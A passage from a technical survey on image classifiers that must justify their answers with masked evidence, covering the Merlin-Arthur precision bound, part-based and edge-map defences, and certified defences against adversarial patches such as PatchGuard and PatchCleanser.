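However, these results don't help much with hidden objects. CLIP scores the whole picture before the selectors choose anything, so Morgana can withhold the word "fedora" but can't cover the hat in the picture. If a real obstacle hid part of an object, CLIP would score the incomplete view, and this training wouldn't have prepared Arthur for those scores.

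### A lower bound on precision

Completeness and soundness are easy to measure on test images, but the precision of a feature is not, because estimating it requires several images that contain the same feature. In photographs, a feature large enough to identify an object may appear only once. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound on precision in terms of completeness and soundness.

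The bound concerns *average precision*, written Pr(M). To find it, draw a random image and let Merlin select a feature from it. Then draw another image at random from all those that contain this feature. Pr(M) is the probability that the two images belong to the same class. For two classes, the theorem states that

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ · ε_s / α) / (1 − ε_c + κ · ε_s / (α · B))

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
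|---|---|---|
| ε_c | completeness error | how often Arthur fails to name the right class on Merlin's masks, in the worse of the two classes |
| ε_s | soundness error | how often Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class, in the worse of the two classes |
| κ | asymmetric feature correlation | how much more tightly a set of features is packed into the images of one class than into those of the other |
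| α | relative success rate | how well Morgana finds usable features compared with Merlin |
| B | class imbalance | the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller |

Suppose Arthur has a completeness error of 5% and a soundness error of 2%, and the other three quantities are 1. The fraction is 0.02 / 0.97, or about 0.021, so average precision is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.021 = 0.929. If κ is 10 instead, the fraction becomes 0.2 / 1.15, or about 0.174, and the lower bound drops to 0.776.

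A high average precision still allows some bad features, but it limits how common they can be. With an average of 0.929, at least about 65% of images must get a feature with a precision of 0.8 or more. This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average. The average shortfall from perfect precision is 0.071, so the shortfall can be greater than 0.2 for at most 0.071 / 0.2, or about 35%, of images.

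The bound also implies that, for two equally common classes, Merlin's features must on average provide at least 1 − H_b(Pr(M)) of the one bit needed to identify the class. This minimum is about 0.63 bits at a precision of 0.929 and only 0.23 bits at 0.776.

### Fish and fruit

The constant κ is needed because a classifier can sometimes score well with features that carry no information about the class. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with 14 imaginary pictures of six different fish and six different fruits. Class A contains six pictures with one fish each and one picture with all six fruits. Class B contains six pictures with one fruit each and one picture with all six fish.

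Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever it can, and Arthur answers accordingly. This strategy fails only for the two crowded pictures. In the picture with all the fruits, Merlin has no fish to show, and Morgana can show a fruit to get the answer "B". The picture with all the fish has the same problem in reverse. Both error rates are therefore 1/7.

But each fish appears in exactly two pictures, one from each class, so seeing a particular fish reveals nothing about the class, and its precision is 50%. The strategy works because the six fish are spread over six pictures in class A but all appear in one picture in class B, which leaves Morgana only one picture to exploit.

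Calculating κ starts with a set of features, such as the fish, and the pictures that contain at least one of them. Only one of these pictures is in class B, and it contains every fish, so a given fish appears there with probability 1. Among the pictures in class A, it appears with probability 1/6. The ratio of the two probabilities is 6. The full definition averages this ratio over images, using the feature with the highest ratio in each, and then takes the maximum over all sets of features and both classes. In this example, κ is 6.

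The bound is then 1 − 1/7 − 1/2, or about 0.357, which is correctly below the true precision of 0.5. If κ were left at 1, the formula would wrongly guarantee a precision of at least 0.714.

A related theorem avoids κ by excluding the images that cause problems. It assumes that Arthur and Morgana both play perfectly. If Arthur fails on a share ε of images, either because Merlin doesn't convince it or because Morgana fools it, then Merlin's features completely determine the class on some set containing at least 1 − ε of all images. In this example, that set is the 12 pictures with a single fish or fruit.

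κ is hard to calculate for real photographs, but it can't exceed the number of different features in one image, which depends on the permitted mask shapes. If a selector can choose any combination of pixels, that number grows exponentially with the size of the image. If it can only place a 14 by 14 pixel window on an MNIST digit, κ is at most 225.

This limit is still too high to be very useful. With κ = 225 and the same error rates as before, the bound is 0.124, far worse than guessing. To guarantee 0.929, the soundness error would have to fall from 2% to about 0.009%, or one image in 11,000. Wäldchen and colleagues suspect that Merlin and Arthur would rarely find a strategy like the fish and fruit in practice, because they would have to learn it from training images and it would have to work on new ones.

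### When Morgana is weaker than Merlin

High soundness may simply mean that Morgana is bad at its job. The relative success rate α accounts for this. Suppose Merlin gets Arthur to answer "3" by showing certain features. Consider every image, 3 or 8, that contains at least one of them. Then

α = (how often Morgana gets "3" from those 8s) / (how often Merlin gets "3" from those 3s)

The definition uses the lower of the two values found with each digit as the target. If Merlin succeeds on 96% of those 3s and Morgana on 48% of those 8s, α is 0.5. Morgana only has to reuse Merlin's features about as reliably as Merlin finds them, and doesn't need to find every possible attack.

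The table shows how the guarantee changes with κ and α, for a completeness error of 5%, a soundness error of 2% and equally common classes.

| κ | α | Average precision is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.929 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.910 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.776 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.654 |
| 225 | 1 | 0.124 |

Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be reasonably high if Morgana uses an algorithm at least as powerful as Merlin's, but they also construct a dataset in which Morgana's task is computationally much harder. On MNIST, the guarantee calculated by assuming that κ and α are small constants always stayed below the measured precision. This supports the assumption for two pairs of digits, but it is little evidence that the assumption holds for photographs.

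### What the bound leaves unproved

The theorem covers two classes. Turan and colleagues extend it to more by treating each class separately, for example as "cat" against everything else. This gives no direct guarantee for the final choice among 1,000 classes, and they did not calculate the bound for their own experiments. The bound would have been of little use for the pixel version on ImageNet, because an average completeness error of about 65% already limits the guarantee to about 0.35.

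Test sets are also finite. If the error rates come from N test images, Wäldchen and colleagues add

√(ln(4/η) / (2N))

to each, where η is the accepted risk that the correction is too small. With 2,000 images and a risk of 5%, this adds 3.3 percentage points, more than the entire soundness error in the example. The guarantee falls from 0.929 to 0.862. A further correction is necessary if the test images differ from those the classifier will meet in use. A feature can have high precision in the dataset and low precision elsewhere, as water does for boats if the dataset has too few pictures of empty sea.

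The most important gap for an attacker is that the bound applies to the precision of Merlin's features and doesn't certify Arthur's answer for every mask. A soundness of 98% means that the Morgana in the experiment failed on 98% of images, and a stronger search might succeed on more images. The theorem also doesn't require the classifier to use boundaries, so it would hold equally well for one that identified every object from a patch of texture.

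### Earlier games between selectors and classifiers

Three earlier designs differ in which networks compete with each other. In one, which Chang and colleagues developed for text in 2019 and Wäldchen and colleagues describe, each class has three networks. A verifier accepts or rejects the evidence for the class, a helpful selector works on examples of the class, and a hostile selector works on all other examples. Ten digits would therefore require thirty networks. Merging them into one verifier (Arthur), one helpful selector (Merlin) and one hostile selector (Morgana) lets all classes share what the network learns about edges and corners. Arthur answers "don't know" where every separate verifier would have rejected the evidence.

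Chang and colleagues also proved that the best strategy for their selectors is to choose informative features, but they assumed that features occur independently. That assumption is unrealistic for images, where one wheel of a car makes a second one much more likely. They also didn't show how informative the chosen features are when the players are imperfect.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a single selector both to help and to mislead the classifier. According to Wäldchen and colleagues, this selector selects evidence for a class picked at random, so with ten classes it supports the right one only a tenth of the time. In one of Anil and colleagues' experiments, the classifier had to decide whether an image contained a plus sign, and the selector sent it the coordinates of a place to look. If there was no plus sign,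 the selector pointed to a patch that looked convincing. Whenever the classifier's accuracy stayed above 75%, the researchers gave the selector more training steps, up to 15 for each classifier step. Eventually the classifier made no false detections, even when the researchers froze it and kept optimising the selector against it.

A patch around a small plus sign shows both its arms and the background next to them, so this experiment comes close to supplying boundary evidence. But the selector could only choose patch locations. It couldn't hide individual pixels to turn another shape into a plus.

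Yu and colleagues (2019) replaced the hostile selector with a hostile classifier. As Wäldchen and colleagues describe it, the selector sends part of the input to a cooperative classifier and the rest to the hostile one, which also predicts the class. The selector does well if the cooperative classifier succeeds and the hostile one does no better than guessing. It therefore has to send the cooperative classifier all the evidence for the class, whereas Merlin can stop once Arthur has enough. Wäldchen and colleagues show that the fish-and-fruit strategy works here too, because only the two crowded pictures give the hostile classifier anything to use.

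In this design, if the selector cuts out a cat exactly along its outline, the adversarial classifier could recognise the cat from the shape of the hole. The selector would do better to cut out a larger, less distinctive region that includes both sides of the outline. That is closer to showing a whole boundary than anything in the Merlin-Arthur game. However, the cooperative classifier is never trained on hostile masks, so it could still mistake part of an 8 for a 3. Adding Morgana might correct this, but no one appears to have tested the combination.

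## Teaching boundaries through labels, parts and architecture

In the Merlin-Arthur game, the classifier has to learn which pixels are good evidence. A developer who already knows that outlines matter can build that knowledge into the classifier, for example by labelling the relevant pixels or by making the network identify an object's parts. Most researchers who have tried this wanted to stop classifiers from relying on backgrounds or to protect them from small pixel changes. They didn't test fragments chosen to resemble another class, so we mostly have to infer how their methods would handle an 8 cut down to a 3.

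### Penalising the wrong reasons

The *input gradient* of a network measures how much its output changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used it to train a network to ignore chosen pixels. An annotator sets A(u) to 1 at every pixel u that should not matter and to 0 elsewhere. The loss for one image is then

L = −log(p_c) + λ₁ · Σᵤ [A(u) · ∂/∂x(u) Σₖ log(pₖ)]² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

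where p_c is the probability of the true class and pₖ runs over all classes. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second grows when a small change to a marked pixel would shift the log-probabilities, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. Ross and colleagues advise raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. If it is much larger, the network does no better than guessing.

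They penalised the gradients of log-probabilities because that worked best in practice, and a two-class example suggests why. Let p be the probability of a 3 and s the difference between the two scores. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of s, so at 95% confidence the factor is about 0.05. For the sum of the two log-probabilities, the factor is 1 − 2p, or −0.9. When the network is confident, a penalty on the gradient of p would therefore be much weaker than one on the gradient of the summed logarithms.

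The main image test added a small grey square to a corner of each MNIST digit. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, the same design scored 96% on the test images, as it did on normal digits. In a simpler experiment, annotations on about 5% of the training images were enough to switch a network from one rule to another.

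To teach a classifier about outlines, a developer could mark everything except a narrow band along the object's edge as irrelevant. This would discourage the network from using texture and scenery, but it wouldn't make it use the whole outline, because relying on one short stretch also avoids the penalty. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients in relevant areas but decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. The penalty also concerns tiny changes in brightness, while a mask can make large ones, such as turning a white pixel dark grey.

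A more basic problem is that annotators usually mark the background as irrelevant, which would include the blank space to the left of a 3. A network trained to ignore that space loses the evidence that distinguishes a 3 from part of an 8.

Later methods take their annotations from segmentation masks, which label each pixel as object or background. *CAMAL* (Hundal, 2026) extracts a map of the network's attention for each training image and adds a loss term that encourages attention inside the labelled region and suppresses it elsewhere. Hundal distinguishes alignment (how well the attention matches the region) from faithfulness (how much the attention influences the decision). The method improved faithfulness by over 35% compared with recent work. Greater faithfulness helps show what a classifier relied on, but a network can attend faithfully to the visible strokes of an 8 and still classify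 them as a 3. If the labelled region stops exactly at the object's edge, the loss again discourages attention to the page beside it.

### Coverage as a formula

Segmentation masks also make it possible to calculate boundary coverage. The formula and the training rule below are illustrations, not a published method.

Let B be the set of neighbouring pixel pairs (p, q) in which p lies on the object and q just outside it. Together these pixels form a band two pixels wide along the labelled outline. The coverage of a mask m is

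C(m) = (1 / |B|) · Σ m(p) · m(q)

where the sum runs over all pairs in B and |B| is their number. The product matters. A mask cut exactly along the outline shows every p and no q, which is about half of the band, but its coverage is zero. Hand-drawn outlines of photographs can be a few pixels off, so a developer might widen the band and require every pixel within a distance r of each boundary point to be visible.

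During training, the developer knows the full outline and can choose the loss according to the coverage. With a threshold t, the rule could be

L = −log(p_c) if C(m) ≥ t

L = −log(p₀ + p_c) if C(m) < t

where p₀ is the probability of "don't know". The second line is the loss that Wäldchen and colleagues use for Morgana's masks, which accepts either the right class or an abstention.

Suppose an 8 has an outline of 80 pairs and a mask leaves 44 of them visible, along the strokes that look like a 3. Coverage is then 55%. If t is 80%, the second line applies, and a classifier that gives "3" a probability of 70%, "8" 10% and "don't know" 20% has the same loss as before, 1.20. A stricter rule that accepts only "don't know" below the threshold would raise the loss to −ln(0.2), or 1.61, but it would also train the classifier to abstain on a crop of a horse's face, which people name easily. Random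 masks would rarely isolate a 3 inside an 8, so either rule would probably still need a hostile selector to supply the hardest examples.

In use, the classifier doesn't have the labelled outline. It could estimate coverage with a segmentation network and abstain when the estimate is low, but the estimate can be too high. For example, suppose the fragment has three strokes that run into the mask, each two pixels wide. A network that detects only the visible strokes would count the 44 visible pairs plus 6 pairs at the cuts, where the outer pixel is hidden. Estimated coverage would be 44 out of 50, or 88%, so the classifier wouldn't abstain. True coverage is only 55%, because most of the missing outline belongs to strokes that the network didn't detect.

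A better check would use the location of the gaps. Any stroke that runs into the mask could continue behind it, so even one such gap could be enough reason to abstain. But this rule would also reject a complete 3 with a small scratch across it, unless the classifier could rule out every other digit.

### Edge maps as an extra input

Edge detectors provide outlines without labelling. The Canny detector, a standard algorithm, produces a map of the pixels where brightness changes sharply. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Borji, 2020) adds this map to the image as an extra channel, on the grounds that small pixel changes barely affect the detected edges.

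Borji combined the edge map with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images as well as clean ones. The main attack was projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the network's loss, up to a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255, a network trained on images alone classified 45.0% of the attacked images correctly. A network that also received a freshly computed edge map reached 66.1%. A network given only the edge maps classified 49.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 88.7% for one given the photographs.

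The improvement under attack may be smaller than it looks. The attack altered the edge channel along with the colours, and Borji's system then replaced the altered edges with newly computed ones. Without this step, the network's accuracy was 15.5%. Canny's output is also binary, so it gives an attacker no useful gradient.

Borji examined this by replacing Canny with HED, a neural network whose edge maps change smoothly with the image. Attacks completely fooled a classifier trained on HED edges. The same attacked images mostly failed to fool the classifier that used Canny, as did images made with a network trained to imitate Canny. This is only moderately reassuring, because an attacker could run Canny itself and use the imitation only to estimate gradients.

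Edge maps also don't show what each edge belongs to. The stripes on a shirt, the side of a building and the border of a mask all appear as lines. The edge map of a cat shape cut from a black image would contain a clean outline of a cat, so this defence could make cut-out shapes more convincing. A grey fill in the masked 8 would at least leave lines along the cuts, but the network would need training to lower its confidence in response to them.

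Edge maps may suit objects with simple, standardised outlines. *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022) uses them to protect road-sign classifiers against attackers who cast shadows on the signs, because people recognise signs by their borders and the symbols inside. Edge maps alone may not be enough, according to the paper, which also proposes dividing the image into light and dark areas, an alternative that looked less noisy. A shadow leaves the whole sign in view, so this defence does not have to detect missing parts.

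### Naming the parts first

A part-based classifier identifies pieces such as heads, legs and wheels before it names the object. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues built one from two networks. A segmentation network assigns each pixel to a part or to the background, and a very small classifier then picks the class from that map alone. In one version, the classifier receives only five numbers for each part: a confidence score, the two coordinates of its centre, and its horizontal and vertical spread.

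The two networks train together on

L = (1 − c) · L_class + c · L_parts

where L_class penalises wrong classes, L_parts penalises wrongly labelled pixels, and c sets the balance. Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the system on attacked images. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, again with a limit of 8 levels per pixel. The table shows results on Part-ImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled parts, for different kinds of training labels.

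| Model | Part labels | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Part-based | none | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Part-based | centre of each part | 82.6% | 39.7% |
| Part-based | box around each part | 84.1% | 39.7% |
| Part-based | exact outline of each part | 85.6% | 39.4% |

Part labels clearly help on clean images, but little of the benefit seems to come from precise outlines. A single point in the middle of each part still gives most of the gain, even though it doesn't mark where the part ends. Under attack, the part-based models perform almost identically whatever their labels. Sitawarin and colleagues also found that outlines of whole objects were less useful than part labels. Exact outlines mattered more on another dataset, PASCAL-Part, where they gave a clean accuracy of 77.3%, compared with 66.2% for boxes.

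The advantage of part-based models under attack is larger with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that lets a developer give up some robustness for better accuracy on clean images. Among models with a clean accuracy of about 91% on Part-ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 7.7% for the ResNet-50 and 24.1% for the best part-based model.

Sitawarin and colleagues also designed attacks aimed at the segmentation network, but none beat AutoAttack. In the images that fooled the system, the segmentation network still separated object from background and kept the shape of each part, but it mislabeled the parts, and the predicted class depended on those labels. For example, it might label a dog's head as a bird's head.

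None of this teaches the system to reject a fragment. If a mask hides an animal's legs, the small classifier receives low scores for legs but still chooses the highest-scoring class. It could learn to abstain only if training included such inputs and allowed abstention.

### Rules for how parts connect

The closest published method to a rule about wholeness is ROCK, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, designed around links between parts. A bird's head should touch its torso, for instance, and so should its legs. ROCK segments the image into parts, keeps the largest connected piece of each, and treats two parts as linked if together they form one connected region. The score for a class c is

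S_c = Σ N_r · match(r) · P_r / Σ N_r

where r runs over the links expected for that class. N_r is how often the link occurs in the training images, match(r) is 1 if the link is present and 0 otherwise, and P_r adds up the segmentation network's confidence over the pixels of both parts.

Suppose the expected links for birds are head to torso (seen in 900 training images), torso to wing (600) and torso to legs (500). If a branch hides the wings and legs, only the first link can count, and it carries 900/2,000, or 45%, of the total weight. The bird score therefore drops when parts are missing, but ROCK can still label the image a bird because it always returns the class with the highest score, however low that score is.

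A developer could require a minimum score before the classifier answers, but the current formula isn't suited to this. P_r is a sum over pixels, so a small, complete bird could score lower than a large fragment. Dividing P_r by the area of the parts would remove that effect. Even then, a link only shows that two visible parts touch, not whether a part continues behind the mask.

On a ten-class set of photographs, ROCK classified 80.7% of clean images correctly, about the same as a ResNet-50. Li, Wang and colleagues attacked ROCK in five ways. Four attacks targeted the segmentation network, for example by pushing every pixel towards "background" or by assigning part names at random. The fifth targeted the final score and skipped the yes-or-no test for links. With changes of one brightness level, this last attack was the most effective and cut ROCK's accuracy to 28.2%, while PGD cut the ResNet's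 to 3.5%. A version with parts but no links scored 19.4%, so the links appear to contribute. In one comparison after adversarial training, ROCK was only slightly ahead, with 26.8% against the ResNet's 25.4% under AutoAttack at 8 levels.

These figures may also be too favourable, because match(r) jumps between 0 and 1 and so hides the gradient from an attacker, much as Canny does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on ROCK, warn in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* that ROCK's robustness may be overestimated for this reason.

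Their own method avoids the problem by using parts only in training. Small extra layers predict part maps from inside an ordinary network, and the developer removes these layers after training. This requires many labels. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on a dataset with 100 labelled images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a segmentation network then labelled the remaining training images. Under attacks of up to 4 levels, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 39.1%. Training on the human labels without the automatic ones lowered accuracy to 33.0%, possibly because the network overfitted to the labelled images.

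With the extra layers gone, an attacker has no separate segmentation network to target, but the classifier also has no list of parts to check for gaps. A developer who wants the classifier to refuse incomplete objects would need to keep some form of that list.

### UnMask

UnMask keeps such a list and uses it to check another network's answer. In the system that Freitas, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *UNMASK*, describe, an ordinary classifier first names the object. A separate network then looks for 44 kinds of parts, and UnMask compares the parts it finds, F, with those expected for the named class, E:

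J = |E ∩ F| / |E ∪ F|

This ratio, called the Jaccard similarity (J), is the number of parts in both sets divided by the number in either. If an attack makes the classifier label a bicycle as a bird, the second network might detect wheels, a saddle and a frame, while the expected parts for a bird are a beak, wings and a tail. The two sets share no parts, so J is 0. When J is too low, UnMask flags the image and switches to the class whose parts match best.

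In its best-known result, UnMask detected 96.75% of attacks and wrongly flagged 9.66% of clean images. Half of the test images had been attacked. If only 1 in 100 had been, 10,000 images would produce about 97 correct alarms and 956 false ones. The test also used only three classes, which shared few parts. Classes that shared more parts were harder to protect, and Freitas and colleagues suggest choosing classes that share as few as possible.

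The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but not UnMask. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that nobody had evaluated UnMask against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker would have to fool both the classifier and the part detector, which is harder, but the part detector is also a neural network and open to the same kinds of attack.

UnMask handles fragments less well, because it can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the parts are the segments of a clock digit, so that an 8 has seven and a 3 has five. If a mask hides all of an 8 except the five segments it shares with a 3, J is 5/5 for a 3 and 5/7 for an 8. If the first classifier answered "3", UnMask would accept it without an alarm. If the first classifier answered "8" and the threshold was strict, UnMask would change the answer to "3". In general, the rule favours the class with fewer parts, and a fragment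 of a complicated object often fits a simpler one perfectly.

Different classes of photographed objects also share parts. In UnMask's list, cars and buses both have doors, windows, mirrors, headlights and licence plates, so a visible door and window can't separate them. The list also ignores arrangement, so five loose wheels count the same as one. To rule out the 8, UnMask would need evidence that the two missing segments were visibly dark and not just undetected. A third status, "hidden", would let it record this difference and abstain when a decisive part might be behind the mask.

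### Choosing a mask before classifying

Another group of networks first selects the important part of an image and then classifies only that part. Ordinary attention maps differ because researchers often apply them after the network has processed the whole image. By then, background information has spread into the features at every position, so masking those features can't remove it.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, apply the mask to the input of a second network instead. The first network looks at the whole image and divides it into background and up to K object parts. It learns to do this from class labels alone, with additional losses that encourage parts to differ from one another and to keep the same meaning across images. The second network is a vision transformer, whose tiles exchange information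 according to

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √D + M) · V

Here Q, K and V are matrices computed from the tiles, D sets the scale, and M is the mask matrix, whose entry for tiles i and j is 0 if both are selected and −∞ otherwise. Softmax turns −∞ into a weight of exactly zero, so no pixel in an unselected tile can reach the final classifier.

The benefit appears when backgrounds change. Aniraj and colleagues trained their system, iFAM, on photographs of 200 bird species and tested it on the same birds with unfamiliar backgrounds. The table also includes two systems that use masks from a segmentation network trained on labelled outlines.

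| System | Usual backgrounds | Unfamiliar backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 transformer, no mask | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| Labelled outlines, mask applied late | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Labelled outlines, mask applied to the input | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| iFAM with 4 parts, no outline labels | 90.1% | 86.1% |

The two middle rows suggest that good outlines help much less if the mask is applied late. The losses that shape the parts also matter. Without them, and with a single part, iFAM becomes a standard selector-classifier pair, and its accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds falls to 80.2%. Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs can learn to encode the class in the mask. Their zero weights don't prevent this, because the first network receives the whole image and the selected tiles keep their positions.

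Visible masks make some mistakes easy to correct. In a test with cats and dogs, one of the eight learned parts picked out indoor furnishings, because the training photographs mostly showed cats indoors. Removing that part raised accuracy on the harder group, dogs indoors, from 78.8% to 81.7% without retraining. The researchers could also drop tiles that looked unlike any part seen in training. This is the closest iFAM comes to flagging an unfamiliar image, but it reclassifies those tiles as background and still names a class from the rest.

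Removing the background can make a fragment harder to distinguish from a complete shape. Given a complete 3, the first network would probably select the strokes and discard most of the page. Given an 8 with its left side hidden, it might select the same strokes and discard the gap. The second network could then receive nearly identical tiles, even if the original images were easy to tell apart. Tiles that straddle an outline contain some of the page, so the loss depends on tile size and on how many tiles the first network selects.

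The first network is also a new target for attackers. Small pixel changes might cause it to treat the left strokes of a complete 8 as background. The system would then create the fragment itself and pass it on with no sign that anything was missing. Aniraj and colleagues tested changed backgrounds and misleading objects, but not deliberate attacks, so how easily this could happen is unknown.

One possible fix is to add a ring of extra tiles around the selected region, so that the second network receives both sides of each outline. That network would also need a signal for hidden tiles, a "don't know" output, and training on adversarial masks. The ring would let some background back in, and with it some of the bias that iFAM was built to remove.

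## Defences against occluders and patches

Most research on partly hidden objects has the opposite aim to a boundary rule. Researchers train classifiers to name the class from whatever is visible, so that a car is still classified as a car when a lamp post hides its middle. Security researchers study a related problem, the *adversarial patch*. This is a small area of the image that an attacker fills with any pattern, for example by sticking a printed square onto the object. The best defences against patches hide parts of the image and come with mathematical proofs of robustness. Almost all of them must name a class for every image, which makes them hard to combine with a classifier that refuses to label fragments.

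### Training on covered objects

Cutout (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) blanks out a random square of each training image and keeps the label. The network can't rely on any single region, because that region is sometimes missing. CutMix (Yun and colleagues, 2019) fills the gap with a piece of another training image and splits the label in proportion to area. If a piece of a cat photograph covers a quarter of a dog photograph, the target label is 75% dog and 25% cat.

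Like random cropping, Cutout and CutMix train the network to classify fragments. Under Cutout, an 8 that loses its left strokes keeps the label "8", although the remaining ink matches a 3. CutMix pastes a fragment of one image into another and trains the network to predict the fragment's class too. If the same visible pixels came equally often from 8s and 3s, the network would minimise its loss by giving each digit a probability of 50%, and a confidence threshold could catch the image. But a random square rarely cuts a clean 3 out of an 8, so training includes few such images, while an attacker can search for them.

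Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020) search for the occluder's position instead of choosing it at random. They slide a grey rectangle across the image, find where it raises the network's loss most, and then optimise the pattern inside it. They train the network on the resulting image with its original label. This resembles training against Morgana, except that the loss counts only the true class as correct, so it penalises an abstention as much as a wrong answer.

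Compositional networks, which Kortylewski and colleagues developed around the same time, include a model of the occluder. A convolutional network first produces a feature vector f(u) for each position u. The classifier then explains each vector either as part of the object or as something in front of it, whichever fits better. In simplified form, the score for class c is

S(c) = Σᵤ max(log p(f(u) | c), log p(f(u) | occluder))

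Suppose a door is likely at one position under the car model, but the image shows a lamp post there. The log-probability might be −12 under the car model and −5 under the occluder model, so that position contributes −5. Without the occluder model, a few covered positions could outweigh many that fit a car well.

For an 8 with its left side covered, this score would be nearly tied between 3 and 8, because the visible strokes fit both digits and the occluder model fits the covered positions equally well for both. The classifier would still output whichever digit scored slightly higher. However, it also produces a map of the positions it marks as covered, which a boundary rule needs. A developer could make the classifier abstain whenever the two leading classes differ mainly at those positions, though this suggestion is untested.

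### Limiting how far a patch can reach

Training makes a classifier harder to fool but doesn't prove that no patch will work. A *certified* defence provides such a proof for individual images. Its certified accuracy is the share of test images that it provably classifies correctly under every attack in a stated set. The attack is usually one square patch of a given size, with any content and at any location.

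In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) first examined why small patches are so effective. The *receptive field* of a feature is the part of the image that can influence it. In a ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the usual input image, so one patch can affect nearly every feature. A patch covering 3% of the image made the network misclassify 99.9% of the ImageNet photographs they tested. The patch created a few extremely large feature values, which dominated the average that determines the class.

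PatchGuard therefore uses networks with small receptive fields, such as BagNets, which score small image patches separately. If the attacker's patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field is r pixels wide, and neighbouring features are s pixels apart, the patch can affect a window of at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, the window is 6 by 6 features.

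The defence then finds, for each class, the window that contains the most evidence for that class, and deletes it. It adds up the remaining evidence and chooses the class with the highest total. Xiang and colleagues call this *robust masking*. The proof is short in its basic version, where the defence always deletes a window. Let t be the evidence for a wrong class outside the attacked window, e the evidence the attacker creates inside it, and e′ the evidence in the window that the defence deletes. What remains is

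t + e − e′

The defence deletes the window with the most evidence, so e′ ≥ e and the remainder can't exceed t. This means the defence removes a very strong patch, and any weaker patch it leaves in place adds too little evidence to matter.

To certify an image, the developer also needs to know the least evidence that could remain for the true class. Suppose "dog" has 100 units of evidence, 20 of them in the attacked window. The attacker can reduce those 20 to zero, and the defence may then delete another window containing 15, leaving 65. If "cat" has at most 40 units outside the attacked window, the answer is still "dog". The developer repeats this comparison for every window and every wrong class.

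PatchGuard sets negative scores to zero, because a patch could otherwise use them to cancel the evidence for the true class. This discards some boundary evidence, since blank page beside a stroke can no longer count against an 8, though it can still count in favour of a 3. The small receptive fields also limit accuracy. On ImageNet, the BagNet version classified 54.6% of clean images correctly and certified 26.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image.

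### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) removes the need for small receptive fields by masking the image itself, so it can use any classifier. It has a fixed set of masks, each hiding one square of the image, and at least one mask must cover the whole patch wherever it is.

For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions in each direction, the distance between neighbouring masks and the width of each hidden square are

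s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

For an image 224 pixels wide (n = 224) and a square patch 39 pixels wide (p = 39), which covers about 3% of the image, three mask positions in each direction give nine masks, each hiding a square 100 pixels wide. Six positions give 36 masks with squares 69 pixels wide. If a patch extends past the right edge of one square, it starts at or beyond the left edge of the next, so the next square covers it.

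PatchCleanser classifies an image in up to three steps:

1. It applies each mask separately and collects the answers. If they all agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each minority answer in turn, keeps the mask that produced it, and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If all the two-mask answers agree with the minority answer, it returns that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer from the first round.

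The classifier usually labels a clean photograph of a dog "dog" under every mask, so PatchCleanser can stop after the first step. If a patch makes most of the answers "cat", the mask that covers the patch should still give "dog", and the answer should stay "dog" under every second mask. A mask that leaves part of the patch visible may give another wrong answer, such as "fox". That answer should change once a second mask covers the patch, and PatchCleanser then discards it.

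### Why every pair of masks is enough

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are the same. If it does, no patch of the stated size can make PatchCleanser return a wrong class.

This holds because an attacked image and a clean image become identical once a mask hides the patch. The classifier must therefore label the attacked image correctly under that mask, and must still do so when any second mask is added.

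A wrong answer could only come from one of the three steps. The first-round answers can't all agree on a wrong answer, because the answer under M is right. In the second round, the mask that gave a wrong minority answer is also paired with M. That pair hides the patch too, so the classifier gives the right answer, which breaks the required agreement.

If the majority answer is wrong, the right answer is in the minority, because mask M produced it. Adding any second mask to M gives the right answer again, so the right answer passes the test and PatchCleanser returns it instead of the majority answer.

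The check is practical because the order of the two masks doesn't matter. Nine masks give 45 distinct images, 36 from pairs of different masks and nine from using the same mask twice. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs and 36 repeats, or 666 images. If the classifier is right on all 666, the check covers every possible pattern and location of the patch, with no need to generate attacks. A wrong answer on any of them makes the proof fail, though the image may still be safe in practice.

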